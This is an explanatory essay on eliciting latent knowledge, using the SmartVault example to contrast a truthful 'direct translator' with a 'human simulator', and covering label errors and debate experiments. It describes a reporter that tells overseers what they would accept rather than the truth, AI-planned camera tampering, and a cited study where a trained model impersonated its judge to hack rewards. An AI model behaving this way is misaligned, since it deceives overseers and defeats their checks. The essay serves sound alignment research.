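# The human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge, and the gap between knowing and caring

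## The guarded diamond and the two ways of answering

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a machine-learning model to report what it knows, including what its human overseers cannot see or check. The knowledge is latent because the model uses it to produce an output that does not state it. For example, a trading system may buy a stock because it has inferred from indirect signs that a merger is coming, while its owners see only the purchase. If they could ask the system what it knows and rely on the answer, they could judge the purchase by the facts behind it. But people have to train the system to answer, and they can mark its answers right or wrong only as far as they themselves can tell.

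*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) named the problem and introduced its standard example. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for training methods that would keep AI systems safe even under pessimistic assumptions about how those systems work inside.

### The SmartVault

In the example, a diamond is kept in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and actuators such as doors, locks and traps. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them instead. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate these forecasts, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then goes through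 many action sequences and picks one whose forecast should be rated highly.

When a plan is too complicated for a person to follow step by step, as many are, the raters have only the footage to go on. The footage shows a diamond if the plan keeps the thief out, but also if the plan swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells the scenario with a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The raters approve of all these forecasts because they look the same on camera.

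Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to add more cameras, or guards who walk in and look, but they do not want to depend on them. A sufficiently elaborate plan might defeat the extra sensors too. A guard who writes reports is also a sensor, and a capable system could incapacitate the guard and forge the report. They also dislike that the owner would have to keep adding instruments, year after year, to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They would rather get the information from the predictor, which in some sense already has it.

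The case that the predictor already has the relevant information is easiest to see by comparing two plans. In both, a thief reaches the pedestal. In the first, he takes the diamond in the open, and the later frames show a bare pedestal. In the second, he hangs a screen painted with the pedestal and diamond in front of the camera, then takes the real diamond, and the later frames still show a diamond. A predictor that forecasts both sets of frames correctly must have some internal trace of the screen, because the screen is what makes them differ.

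This argument covers only facts that affect the footage. Once the screen is up, whether the thief takes the diamond may make no difference to the footage, and training on footage alone would then give a model no reason to work it out. If the screen might later slip or tear, there is a reason, because the forecast then depends on what is behind it. Christiano and colleagues build this restriction into their informal criteria for knowledge. Among other things, the fact must have observable effects, and some feature of the model's computation must lower its prediction error by tracking the fact. They offer no formal definition and argue that they can do without one for now, since the failures they discuss are blatant. That seems fair for a missing diamond but would be harder to defend for subtler facts. They deliberately exclude those by asking only for answers to plain questions about the outside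 world that a person would understand and that have a clear right answer.

### From the predictor's state to an answer

In ARC's design, the reporter is a second output branch on the predictor's network that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. It shares the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening. Let *z* be the predictor's latent state, its internal representation of the situation. Let *o* be the observations, which are everything a human judge sees, namely the actions and the video before and after them.

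People cannot supply trustworthy answers for the elaborate plans, so the first training method to try uses easy cases. A weak AI controls the actuators, so every plan is simple enough for people to follow and any tampering is obvious. People label these cases, and the reporter is trained to match the labels in the hope that it will still answer correctly when the plans get harder. This could work because the predictor already represents what is happening, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to put that representation into words.

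Whether it does so depends on which function from *z* to answers the reporter has learned. To make the possibilities concrete, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the human labellers reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, in which an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a table of how probable its values are, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Together, the tables determine a probability for every complete state of affairs. Inference means setting the observed nodes to their observed values and working out the probabilities of the rest. In principle, one can do this by listing every possible world, removing those that conflict with the observations and rescaling the probabilities of those that remain. In a large net this is far too slow, so a real system would have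 to approximate.

In a toy version of the labeller's net, suppose that before seeing the later video she assigns 90 per cent to no theft, 9.9 per cent to a theft in the open and 0.1 per cent to a theft behind a convincing screen. She can't interpret the list of actuator movements, so it doesn't change these probabilities. The video then shows the diamond, which rules out a theft in the open and raises the probability that the diamond is still there to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.001), or about 99.9 per cent. If there was a screen, she is wrong because the evidence she has favours no theft, even though her net includes the possibility of a screen and her reasoning is sound.

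The predictor's net is different and may be much larger. Its nodes might represent the voltage on a wire or what occupies each point of the room. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the nodes for the actions and the first part of the video, infers the others, and reads off the second part of the video. If the forecast shows a diamond because a screen hides the theft, some of the inferred nodes have to represent the screen.

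The direct translator (T) is a reporter that maps the predictor's nodes onto the human ones. Suppose the labeller has one node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for each position in space recording what is there. A short routine can then translate between them by going through the positions, finding the diamond, and setting the human node to whichever description fits. After filling in the human net this way, the reporter answers from the same nodes the labeller would have used.

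The human simulator (H) takes only the observations from the predictor: the actions, the first part of the video and the predicted second part. It runs the labeller's inference on them, as in the toy calculation, and answers from the result. H fills in the human net with what a person would believe after watching the video, whereas T uses what a person should believe.

Paul Christiano had put much the same contrast into symbols earlier in 2021, in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let *c* be the map from the predictor's states to states in the human model, and let Answer(*q*, ·) be the ordinary way of answering question *q* from a belief about the world. In the notation used here,

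T(*q*, *z*) = Answer(*q*, *c*(*z*))

H(*q*, *z*) = Answer(*q*, P_human(world | *o*(*z*)))

where *o*(*z*) is the observations that go with state *z*. Everything the predictor has worked out can affect T's answer, as long as *c* carries it over. Only the part that shows up in *o* can affect H's. The same post considers two states of the predictor, one in which a cat really is in the room and one in which a hacked camera shows a cat. The map *c* sends the real cat to "real" and the faked one to "fake". The roundabout route through the video sends both to "real".

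### One theft, two answers

We can now apply both reporters to the screen theft. The vault's search procedure has proposed a plan, and the predictor expects the thief to get in, hang the screen, take the diamond and leave, while the camera shows an apparently untouched diamond throughout. All of this is in *z*. A person then asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal.

T looks up the diamond's position in the predictor's nodes, finds that it is in a robber's pack, and answers no. It could do this as soon as the predictor had computed the theft, before the later footage had been forecast. H needs the finished forecast of the footage. It applies its copy of the labeller's reasoning to that forecast, gets a probability of roughly 99.9 per cent that the diamond is in place, and answers yes.

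Now suppose the screen rips an hour later, in full view of the camera. A person watching would realise what had happened, so H answers no, as T does. H can therefore report tampering, but only tampering that a person would have caught anyway.

| What happens | What the camera shows | T: is the diamond there? | H: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
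| The thief takes the diamond in the open | Bare pedestal | No | No |
| The thief uses a screen, which later rips | Diamond, then a torn screen | No | No |
| The thief uses a screen, which holds | Diamond | No | Yes |

The easy training cases all fall in the first three rows, where the two reporters agree, so labels from those cases can't be used to choose between them. The owner needed the reporter for cases in the fourth row.

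Christiano and colleagues grant that neither people nor neural networks reason by inference in a single tidy Bayes net, but the simplification suits their method, a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker looks for any coherent situation in which it would fail. The strategy has to work however the predictor reasons, and a predictor that uses a Bayes net is logically and physically possible, so one failure there is enough to reject the strategy. They add that a real, messy network probably does something like this inference at least some of the time. A Bayes-net example can therefore show that a training method isn't guaranteed to work, but experiments are needed to find out how often a real network would be a human simulator.

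The function *c* raises a less obvious difficulty. In the diamond example the right translation is clear, but Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no general account of what the translating functions should do, or even of why we should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the human net both make good predictions because each somehow corresponds to the same reality, and that a translation would go from one net to reality and from there to the other net. This intuition is harder to make precise the more the two sets of concepts differ. When the predictor's concepts don't match human ones at all, there is an ontology mismatch, where "ontology" means the things and properties a model uses to describe the world.

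The names of the two reporters are still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, an August 2026 paper on getting language models to behave as they would under stronger oversight, explains ELK by contrasting the two.

### Where the problem came from

Christiano had been writing about the problem since 2020, when he blogged about knowledge that a model builds up because it helps with prediction, but that its trainers have no straightforward way to get out of it. He returned to the subject in several posts in mid-2021. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he imagined training an AI to do some task, such as making money, and also to answer questions about what is happening in the world, with labels only for questions that people can answer reliably. He hoped it would learn the "intended policy" of answering honestly to the best of its ability, but worried that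 predicting what a human would say was just as natural to learn. He called the general danger the "instrumental policy", which means answering well only because that gives a low loss (the number that training tries to make small). The human simulator is the form this policy takes when the loss measures disagreement with human labels. Christiano also reported that, after about seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, he thought a large share of the optimists among them were relying on training to produce the honest policy, which made it worth finding a simple case where it might not.

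The translation half of the problem is older. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent whose goal refers to items in its own model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning, so the agent needs a way to translate it into the new model. Christiano and colleagues call the paper the first write-up they know of on ontology identification, the problem of finding human concepts inside an AI's model.

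The diamond also has a predecessor in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, which asks how to build an agent that fills the universe with diamond. The goal seems easy to state, since a diamond is just carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The agent is idealised, with enormous computing power, and it forecasts the bits from its webcam by considering every computer program up to some size. Programmers know what such a program's output means, because it has to match the webcam, but they have no general rule for inspecting an arbitrary program and telling how many diamonds it represents. They also can't ask the agent for pictures of diamonds instead, because it could seize the webcam and show it pictures. The SmartVault poses nearly the same problem, since people can interpret what a model forecasts but not what it represents, and steering by the forecast leads to tampering.

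ARC's announcement of the ELK report describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with much earlier work on this problem, which they called ontology identification. ARC changed the setting more than the problem. The earlier discussions were mostly about giving an agent a goal that would survive strange edge cases, while ARC wanted true answers to direct questions from a network trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss.

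### Knowing and caring

The two reporters also bear on an older claim about AI, that a capable system could understand human values and still not care about them, because having an accurate model of what people want doesn't mean being directed by it. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about truth: a language model has some grasp of what "truth" means, since it has to predict texts that use the word, but it is not trying to tell the truth. One objection to the older claim is that it pictures an AI as a body of knowledge with a separate slot for goals, which trained networks don't have. One training process shapes one set of parameters, so a network that learns from human examples what people want may also learn to act on it. The reply accepts that there is no separate slot and attributes the gap between knowing and caring to the training objective. People can reward only what they are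 able to judge, so training favours answers that people would accept. A network could therefore represent the truth in detail and still be a human simulator, because nothing in its training made its answers depend on the truth where the truth differs from what people would accept.

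## Why the training signal cannot separate the two reporters

In the SmartVault example, human labels can't favour the direct translator over a human simulator that never mispredicts the labeller. The proof is short and requires only a description of where the labels come from.

Suppose the training set contains *n* cases. In each one, a person looks at the observations *o* and answers a question, and that answer becomes the label *y*. The reporter gets the same question and the predictor's latent state *z*, and training adjusts it to bring its answers closer to the labels. Since the person and the reporter always get the same question, we omit it from the notation and write T(*z*) for the direct translator's answer and H(*o*) for the human simulator's.

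### From labels to loss

The labeller has no access to *z*. Her answer depends only on what she sees and how she reasons, and the human simulator is by definition the function that goes from what she sees to what she answers. So

*y* = H(*o*)

H has to include the labeller's faults, because real people write the labels. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes an idealised labeller who does flawless Bayesian inference on the observations, but it adds that real people make errors and have cognitive limits. If our labeller tends to mistake a reflection for a diamond, H(*o*) contains that mistake. Assume for now that she would always give the same answer to the same footage.

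Let ℓ(*a*, *y*) be the loss for giving answer *a* when the label is *y*. It is zero if they match and positive if they don't. A reporter R then has the average loss

L(R) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(R(*zᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

For the simulator, every term is ℓ(H(*oᵢ*), H(*oᵢ*)), which is zero, so L(H) = 0. For the translator, the terms vanish wherever its answer matches the label, which leaves

L(T) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(T(*zᵢ*), H(*oᵢ*)), summed over the cases where T(*zᵢ*) ≠ H(*oᵢ*)

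All the remaining terms are positive, so L(T) ≥ L(H) when the simulator is perfect. The two losses are equal only if the translator agrees with the labeller in every training case.

The translator T can disagree with the labeller because she is wrong about what happened and the predictor is right, or because the predictor is wrong and T reports its mistaken belief. Either way, T's loss goes up and H's stays at zero.

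Adding harder cases to the training set, such as thefts that a screen hides from the labeller, makes the problem worse. The labeller writes "yes", so training penalises T for answering "no" in exactly the kind of case where the owner needs the translator.

Testing on fresh cases doesn't help either. Machine-learning researchers normally check whether a model has learned the right thing by testing it on labelled data held back from training. But the same person produced those labels from the same kind of footage, so H scores perfectly on them too.

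### Changing the loss

The argument still holds if the trainers don't ask the reporter to match labels and instead, for example, have people grade its answers on a scale. Christiano and colleagues write their training procedure as a short program, in which the human's loss function takes the earlier video, the actions, the later video, the question and the answer, but not the latent state *z*.

For any loss of this kind, ℓ(*o*, *a*), and given observations *o*, some answer *a*\*(*o*) has the lowest loss. A reporter that always gives *a*\*(*o*) needs to know only the observations, and no other reporter can have a lower total loss, whatever else it knows. If the loss measures agreement with labels, *a*\*(*o*) is H(*o*). If the loss is a grade, *a*\*(*o*) is the answer a grader would like best after watching the video, and the reporter that gives it is a slightly different human simulator. Christiano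 had made the point informally in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, where he warned that changing the loss doesn't rule out the instrumental policy.

*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest it held in early 2022, describes two worlds in which the camera shows the same picture. The diamond is safe in one, and a thief has taken it in the other. A loss computed from observations and answers has to give "no" the same score in both worlds, so it cannot reward T for telling them apart.

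Separating the two reporters requires adding something to the training signal. This could be labels from people who know more than the footage shows, or a regularizer, which penalizes some property of the reporter itself. Several contestants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since T distinguishes worlds that H treats as the same. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could use *z* as a random seed to pick one of the worlds that the labeller would consider possible, and answer as if that world were real. Its answers would then vary with *z* without depending on where the diamond is. Any addition therefore has to favour the right kind of dependence on *z*, which is much harder to specify than dependence in general.

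### Labels without errors

If the trainers use only easy cases and the labeller never makes a mistake, both reporters have zero loss. The labels then produce no gradient to move the network away from whichever reporter it has reached. Which one it reaches depends on the inductive bias of the training procedure, meaning its tendency to find one solution rather than another when both fit the data equally well.

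Astral Codex Ten describes the AI as choosing between the two reporters for inscrutable reasons or by flipping a coin. The coin flip is a little misleading, because an inductive bias can be strong and consistent. Training might produce the translator almost every time or almost never, and we can't tell which from the labels.

All machine learning faces this problem, since infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples, yet trained networks often do what their designers wanted on new inputs. Christiano and colleagues consider a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it answers "banana". It fits all data collected before 2022, but they set it aside because they expect ordinary regularization to exclude it. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it needs no arbitrary exception and describes the process that actually produced the labels. A statistician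 given the footage and the answers, and asked to model the answers, could reasonably try modeling the person who wrote them.

The tie shows only that the labels don't determine which reporter training will produce. An optimist can accept the derivation and still expect the translator because it seems the more natural solution. That expectation may be right, but it needs support from something other than the labels.

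### Labels with errors

Labellers make mistakes, and these break the tie between the two reporters. Suppose a labeller answers 100,000 yes-or-no questions for a training set and is confident but wrong on 50 of them. Suppose also that the predictor is right in every case and T conveys its beliefs perfectly. T then disagrees with 50 labels, so its error rate against the labels is 0.05 per cent. A perfect simulator reproduces all 50 mistakes and has an error rate of zero. The simulator therefore has the lower loss, even though it is wrong about the diamond 50 times.

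Yudkowsky (2016) made the same argument earlier, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. He imagines teaching an AI what a strawberry is, so that it can put one on a pedestal. User1 places objects in front of the AI's webcam, and User2 presses a button when she sees what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal. A causal chain runs from the strawberry farm to the fruit on the pedestal, then to User2's perception, her judgement and the button. The trainers want the AI to learn about the fruit, but the data record User2's button presses.

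Yudkowsky argues that concepts further along this chain will fit the data better, provided the AI is clever enough to understand them. If strawberries cause User2 to press the button, a model of what makes her press it already includes strawberries, along with other causes that a model of strawberries alone would miss. For example, if she slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, a model that includes the peel on the control-room floor can explain the label, but a model of strawberries can't. Likewise, if some convincing plastic strawberries get into the training data, the most accurate model of the labels includes what makes a person think something is a strawberry.

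The AI could not resolve this ambiguity by experiment. If it made a plastic strawberry to find out whether the trainers meant real fruit or whatever looks like fruit to User2, she would press the button, and the result would favour the wrong concept. Yudkowsky concludes that for a sufficiently advanced AI, the most accurate classifier will always take account of User2 and anything else that might press the button.

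His banana peel also shows that a reporter can be more accurate than a human simulator as defined here. The peel is not in the footage of the pedestal, so a reporter that used information about it could outperform one that only simulated User2's judgement. Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (2021) allows for this by describing the bad model as one that predicts whatever the data-generating process puts into the training set. The difference hardly matters in the SmartVault, because both the human simulator and Christiano's bad model say that the diamond is safe when a screen theft succeeds.

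#### Random and systematic errors

A mistake helps the simulator only if the simulator can predict it. Suppose the 50 wrong labels come from slips of the hand unrelated to the footage, the question or anything else available to the reporter. H answers as the labeller normally would, so it misses all 50, and so does T. They tie again, each with an error rate of 0.05 per cent.

More generally, let a label to a yes-or-no question be H(*o*) with probability 1 − ε and the opposite with probability ε, independently of everything else. Let *d* be the fraction of cases in which T disagrees with H. Where they agree, each has an expected error rate of ε. Where they disagree, H is still wrong about the label with probability ε, but T is wrong with probability 1 − ε. The expected error rates are

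H: ε

T: ε + *d*(1 − 2ε)

As long as labels match the labeller's normal judgement more than half the time, the difference *d*(1 − 2ε) can't be negative, so random noise can't turn a disadvantage for T into an advantage. It makes both reporters look worse and narrows the gap between them. With 10 per cent noise, the gap shrinks to 80 per cent of *d*.

Systematic errors follow a pattern. If the labeller is fooled whenever light reflects off the display case in a certain way, H can learn that pattern from the footage. Whether an error counts as random depends partly on the model. User2's slip looks random to a model that can detect only the pedestal, but systematic to one that can also detect banana peels, so a more capable model will find patterns in errors that were noise to a weaker one.

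There is reason to think that many human errors are systematic. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a paper on learning human values by asking people questions, predicts that different ways of asking will interact differently with people's biases, and so produce better or worse answers. A reporter receives the question, so it could learn how its wording affects people's answers.

This sort of problem arises when the reporter answers in free text, even if the labeller is perfectly informed. A commenter on Christiano's post about the naive strategy pointed out that many sentences can correctly answer the same question, and that predicting which one a person would write takes a fairly good understanding of how that person thinks. A loss that required the labeller's exact wording would penalise T for true answers worded differently and reward H for predicting the wording.

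#### How much error an inductive bias can absorb

If training had some bias in favour of the translator, a few labelling errors would not matter. Suppose a regularizer makes the training procedure select T unless H matches at least 80 more labels. In the invented data set H matches only 50 more, so the procedure selects T. Christiano and colleagues call this tolerance a "margin of error", and argue that any training method that reliably found the translator with perfect data would have one.

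But more data eventually overcomes a fixed head start. At the same rate of mistakes, 200,000 labels would contain 100 errors, and training would favor H. On this basis, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* makes the strong claim that if trainers keep collecting data, sometimes make mistakes and do nothing clever about them, training will end up at the bad model however good the inductive bias is. The claim treats the bias like a prior probability, which enough evidence will outweigh. More data would not outweigh a penalty in this way if the trainers scaled up the penalty to match. But in ordinary training, more data of the same quality can make the result worse.

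### What can be done about errors

Yudkowsky puts more emphasis on errors in the data than Christiano's group does. Christiano and colleagues discuss them in an appendix, because the naive method could produce a human simulator even with perfect labels and because they see many promising ways to remove or tolerate errors. They think the disagreement is about which part of the problem to work on first.

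One of their proposals is to stop penalising the reporter for every difference from a label. For each answer A, the trainers generate an alternative answer A′ and ask a person to compare them. A gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise. This works for free text because a true answer in unfamiliar words is not clearly worse than one in familiar words. It also lets an unsure person decline to penalise either answer. In a comment thread on his earlier post, subtitled *A problem and three ideas*, Christiano says that people should judge only when a comparison is a "slam dunk", because otherwise the policy that predicts human answers will outperform the honest one.

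Reporters are harder to judge when their answers are probabilities. If the diamond stays in the room, a reporter that gave this a 10 per cent chance isn't clearly worse than one that gave it 90 per cent. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by having the predictor draw one course of events from the possibilities it predicts. The reporter then says whether the diamond is in the room in that course of events, and its answer is either right or wrong. To estimate a probability, one can draw many times and count how often the diamond is there.

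This loss can penalise the translator only when the labeller is confident and wrong. A further proposal is therefore to train an AI critic to point out how a person's answer might be wrong. The labeller might be sure that the diamond is safe until the critic mentions that the camera's feed could be a recording. She would then withhold judgement, and the case would not penalise the translator. She can do this often, as long as enough confident labels remain. Christiano and colleagues expect the critic's task to be fairly easy for a model that can already predict both what will happen and what people will say about it.

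They also concede that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might be able to make a person doubt anything. They hope to prevent this with methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, so the remedy depends on another alignment technique working. Also, if people reward the critic in training for objections they find convincing, it may never raise the possibilities they would fail to appreciate, and those are the ones behind the most stubborn errors.

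The required accuracy depends on how much data the reporter needs. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will usually leave the training set free of errors. More efficient learning would help, but some ways of achieving it could backfire. For example, a reporter learns faster if it can reuse parts of the predictor, and one of those parts may be a model of how people behave. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the honest reporter may need a lot of data anyway, because the hardest situations are those in which translation is complicated compared with the predictor.

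They therefore also consider a training set of a billion examples with no errors, which requires an error rate of about one in a billion. They think this may be achievable with realistic levels of care and paranoia, though being extremely careful about every example could cost too much. Someone who labelled one example per second without stopping would take almost 32 years to finish.

To save effort, they suggest concentrating on the examples that most affect which reporter training produces. If a few wrong labels are enough to turn a translator into a simulator, those labels must have an unusually large effect on the trained reporter's answers. Trainers could look for them with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributes to a given behaviour. Trainers would need situations where the two reporters answer differently, and would then check which labels push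 the reporter towards the simulator's answer. They could discard those labels or examine them more carefully.

This method is most plausible when there are few errors and an existing bias towards the translator, as Christiano and colleagues assume. If thousands of labels share the same mistake, no single one stands out. Rechecking also works only if the second look is better than the first. A labeller who is confident that a convincing fake is real may well say so again. The same difficulty affects any attempt to measure whether the error rate has fallen to one in a billion, because an audit can count only the mistakes that the auditors are able to recognise.

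All of these remedies remove a disadvantage for the translator without giving it an advantage. Even with perfectly clean data, the two reporters score equally well, and the trainers still need an inductive bias that favors the translator.

### When the simulator is imperfect

So far we have assumed that H predicts the labeller perfectly, which no real network would do. In Christiano and colleagues' design, the reporter receives *z* and not the footage, so a simulator first has to reconstruct what the labeller saw. If *z* lacks a detail that influenced her, the simulator may predict the wrong answer. It also has to approximate her reasoning, which may be slow or idiosyncratic.

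In the earlier example, 50 of the 100,000 invented labels are confidently wrong. If the simulator mispredicts 200 of her answers, its answers differ from 200 labels, while T's still differ from 50.

| Labels the simulator mispredicts | Simulator's error rate | Translator's error rate | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.05% | Simulator |
| 50 | 0.05% | 0.05% | Tie |
| 200 | 0.2% | 0.05% | Translator |

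Training on human labels can therefore favour the truthful reporter, if a simulator makes more errors in predicting the labels than people make in giving them. The remedies for bad data can also help this reporter. If they cut the number of confident mistakes in the labels from 50 to 5, a simulator can mispredict at most five labels and still match the truthful reporter.

A real translator would also make mistakes, for instance by misunderstanding what a word covers. If it mistranslates *t* cases in which the label is right, and the labeller makes *e* confident mistakes, its total is roughly *e* + *t*. It beats a simulator that mispredicts *s* labels when

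*e* + *t* < *s*

Trainers can lower *e* by choosing easy cases, but doing so probably lowers *s* as well. When a thief carries the diamond out in full view of the camera, the simulator needs very little insight into the labeller to predict her answer. Her answers become hard to predict when the footage is confusing, but trainers trust her least in those cases and would leave her labels out. So a carefully chosen training set may barely reveal the simulator's weaknesses.

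A translator that beats a clumsy simulator may still not be the best reporter available. A hybrid could translate in most cases but reproduce 30 of the labeller's 50 mistakes. It would disagree with only 20 labels, compared with 50 for the translator and 200 for the simulator, so training would prefer it to both. Its answer about a successful screen theft would depend on what it had learned from those 30 mistakes. If they all involved reflections on the display case, it might have learned a narrow exception and still report the theft. If it had learned to go by the picture whenever the picture looks clear, it would answer that the diamond is safe.

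The comparison can also change as models improve, because a better model of people lowers *s* while the labeller's mistakes stay in the data. In the invented example, the simulator does better than the translator once it mispredicts fewer than 50 labels. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI might understand strawberries during development and only later come to understand User2's psychology, so that the better-fitting and more dangerous concept becomes available after the trainers have finished testing. A reporter may pass every check at one level of ability because it cannot yet predict its labellers well enough to gain by reproducing their mistakes.

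## What better labels change and what they leave

Christiano and colleagues ask whether better-informed labellers could produce a data set that separates "correct" from "looks correct to a human". They try three ways of improving the labeller, and each time they find a bad reporter that fits the improved labels as well as the translator does.

Suppose the labeller knows some extra facts *k* as well as the observations *o*, so that her labels are H(*o*, *k*). The old simulator, which answers H(*o*), gets some of these labels wrong. But the reporter reads the predictor's latent state *z*, which may contain *k* or enough to work it out. If so, a reporter could extract *k* from *z*, answer as the labeller would, and have zero loss. This new simulator would differ from the translator only where the labeller is still fooled. Better labels leave fewer such cases, but to remove them all the labeller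 would have to know everything relevant that the predictor knows.

### An operator who tampers with the camera

The simplest improvement is to let the labeller make the plan. A trusted person operates the SmartVault's actuators by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what happened. She has an advantage over an equally clever observer because she chose her actions for their effect. If she set out to hijack the camera, she doesn't have to infer the hijacking from the footage.

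Christiano and colleagues suppose that the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds her plan around 9. An observer who studies the video and the actions thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that they were exploited, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. If observers always thought of three vulnerabilities at random, they would think of the one the operator used 3 per cent of the time.

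The operator labels the diamond as gone. A reporter that simulates the observer outputs that it is still there, so its loss goes up. The translator answers correctly as long as the predictor has detected the attack. These labels therefore penalize the human simulator in its original form.

Better labels do not penalize a reporter that uses the same human concepts as the observer but applies them more thoroughly. The observer would have understood vulnerability 9 if the operator had explained it, so she is able to understand everything in the plan. A reporter could check all 100 vulnerabilities, find that the actions exploit number 9, and give the operator's answer.

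Nobody could do this kind of inference perfectly. If an operator encrypted a message, for example, working out the text from the outside would take impossibly long. But the bad reporter only has to match the translator on the training set. When the predictor correctly forecasts a clean picture after an attack, it has presumably detected the attack, and a reporter doing the best inference it can with human concepts should detect it too. When the predictor misses the attack, so does the translator. No training case therefore favours the translator. The weak step is the assumption that the reporter will detect everything the predictor detects, and Christiano and colleagues say they are passing over some subtleties there.

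The surviving reporter fails when the vault's AI uses knowledge that no person has. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory, under conditions that look harmless to a person. The translator would report the attack, but the surviving reporter has no human concept for it and answers that the diamond is safe. A human operator could carry out this attack only by accident. She would then be as surprised as the observer, and her label would be wrong. Using many operators who know different things would add to the human concepts available, but an attack could still fall outside all of them.

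### Assistants who explain

The obvious remedy is to teach the operator about transistors. People extend their understanding by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science", and AI assistants might do much of this work for them. The assistants could also be untrustworthy, so researchers have proposed ways of training them that keep a person in control. In debate, AI systems argue before a human judge, and researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for AI systems to answer, and the systems break those down further until a person can check the smallest pieces directly.

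Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work, so that the assistants learn all they can and describe it honestly. Experiments on debate suggest that this assumption is optimistic, although debate helps.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge claims that experts had checked against the scientific literature. Each person recorded a judgement, read three rounds of argument, and judged again. In the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and the judge could question them. In the consultancy sessions, used for comparison, a single copy argued for an answer that was right half the time. When that copy argued for the wrong answer, about half of the people who had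 started out right gave up their correct view.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which a total of 507 people judged debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, in three turns of at most 100 words. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges in each experiment to start with a false general belief about the topic. They also pooled several judges' answers by weighted voting.

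| Experiment | Help given | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In both experiments, debate moved people towards the truth and a single adviser did not. But guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and even the best figure leaves three labels in ten wrong. Christiano and colleagues hope for error rates low enough to keep mistakes out of the training set. Discarding unsure answers helps somewhat. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with at least 85 out of 100 confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3 to 75.0 per cent, but fewer than three judgements in ten were left. Any pattern in the remaining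 mistakes, such as judges being swayed by certain arguments, would again favour the simulator.

It also matters whether debate improves a judge's understanding or only her answer to the debated question. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking some judges a different question on the same topic afterwards. These judges got 58.4 per cent right, close to the result for the debated question, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from chance.

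AI judges gained less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate helped in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can't establish a general rule, but the conditions make sense, because an assistant can improve a label only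 if it knows something the labeller doesn't and the labeller can tell when the assistant is right.

#### Debate as a training signal

The debaters in these experiments were not trained to win. This matters for ELK because training would teach a model to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. When this judge saw only the solution, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to insert text impersonating the judge, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did so almost every time.

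Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to also play a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy now peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic, and did not collapse afterwards. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

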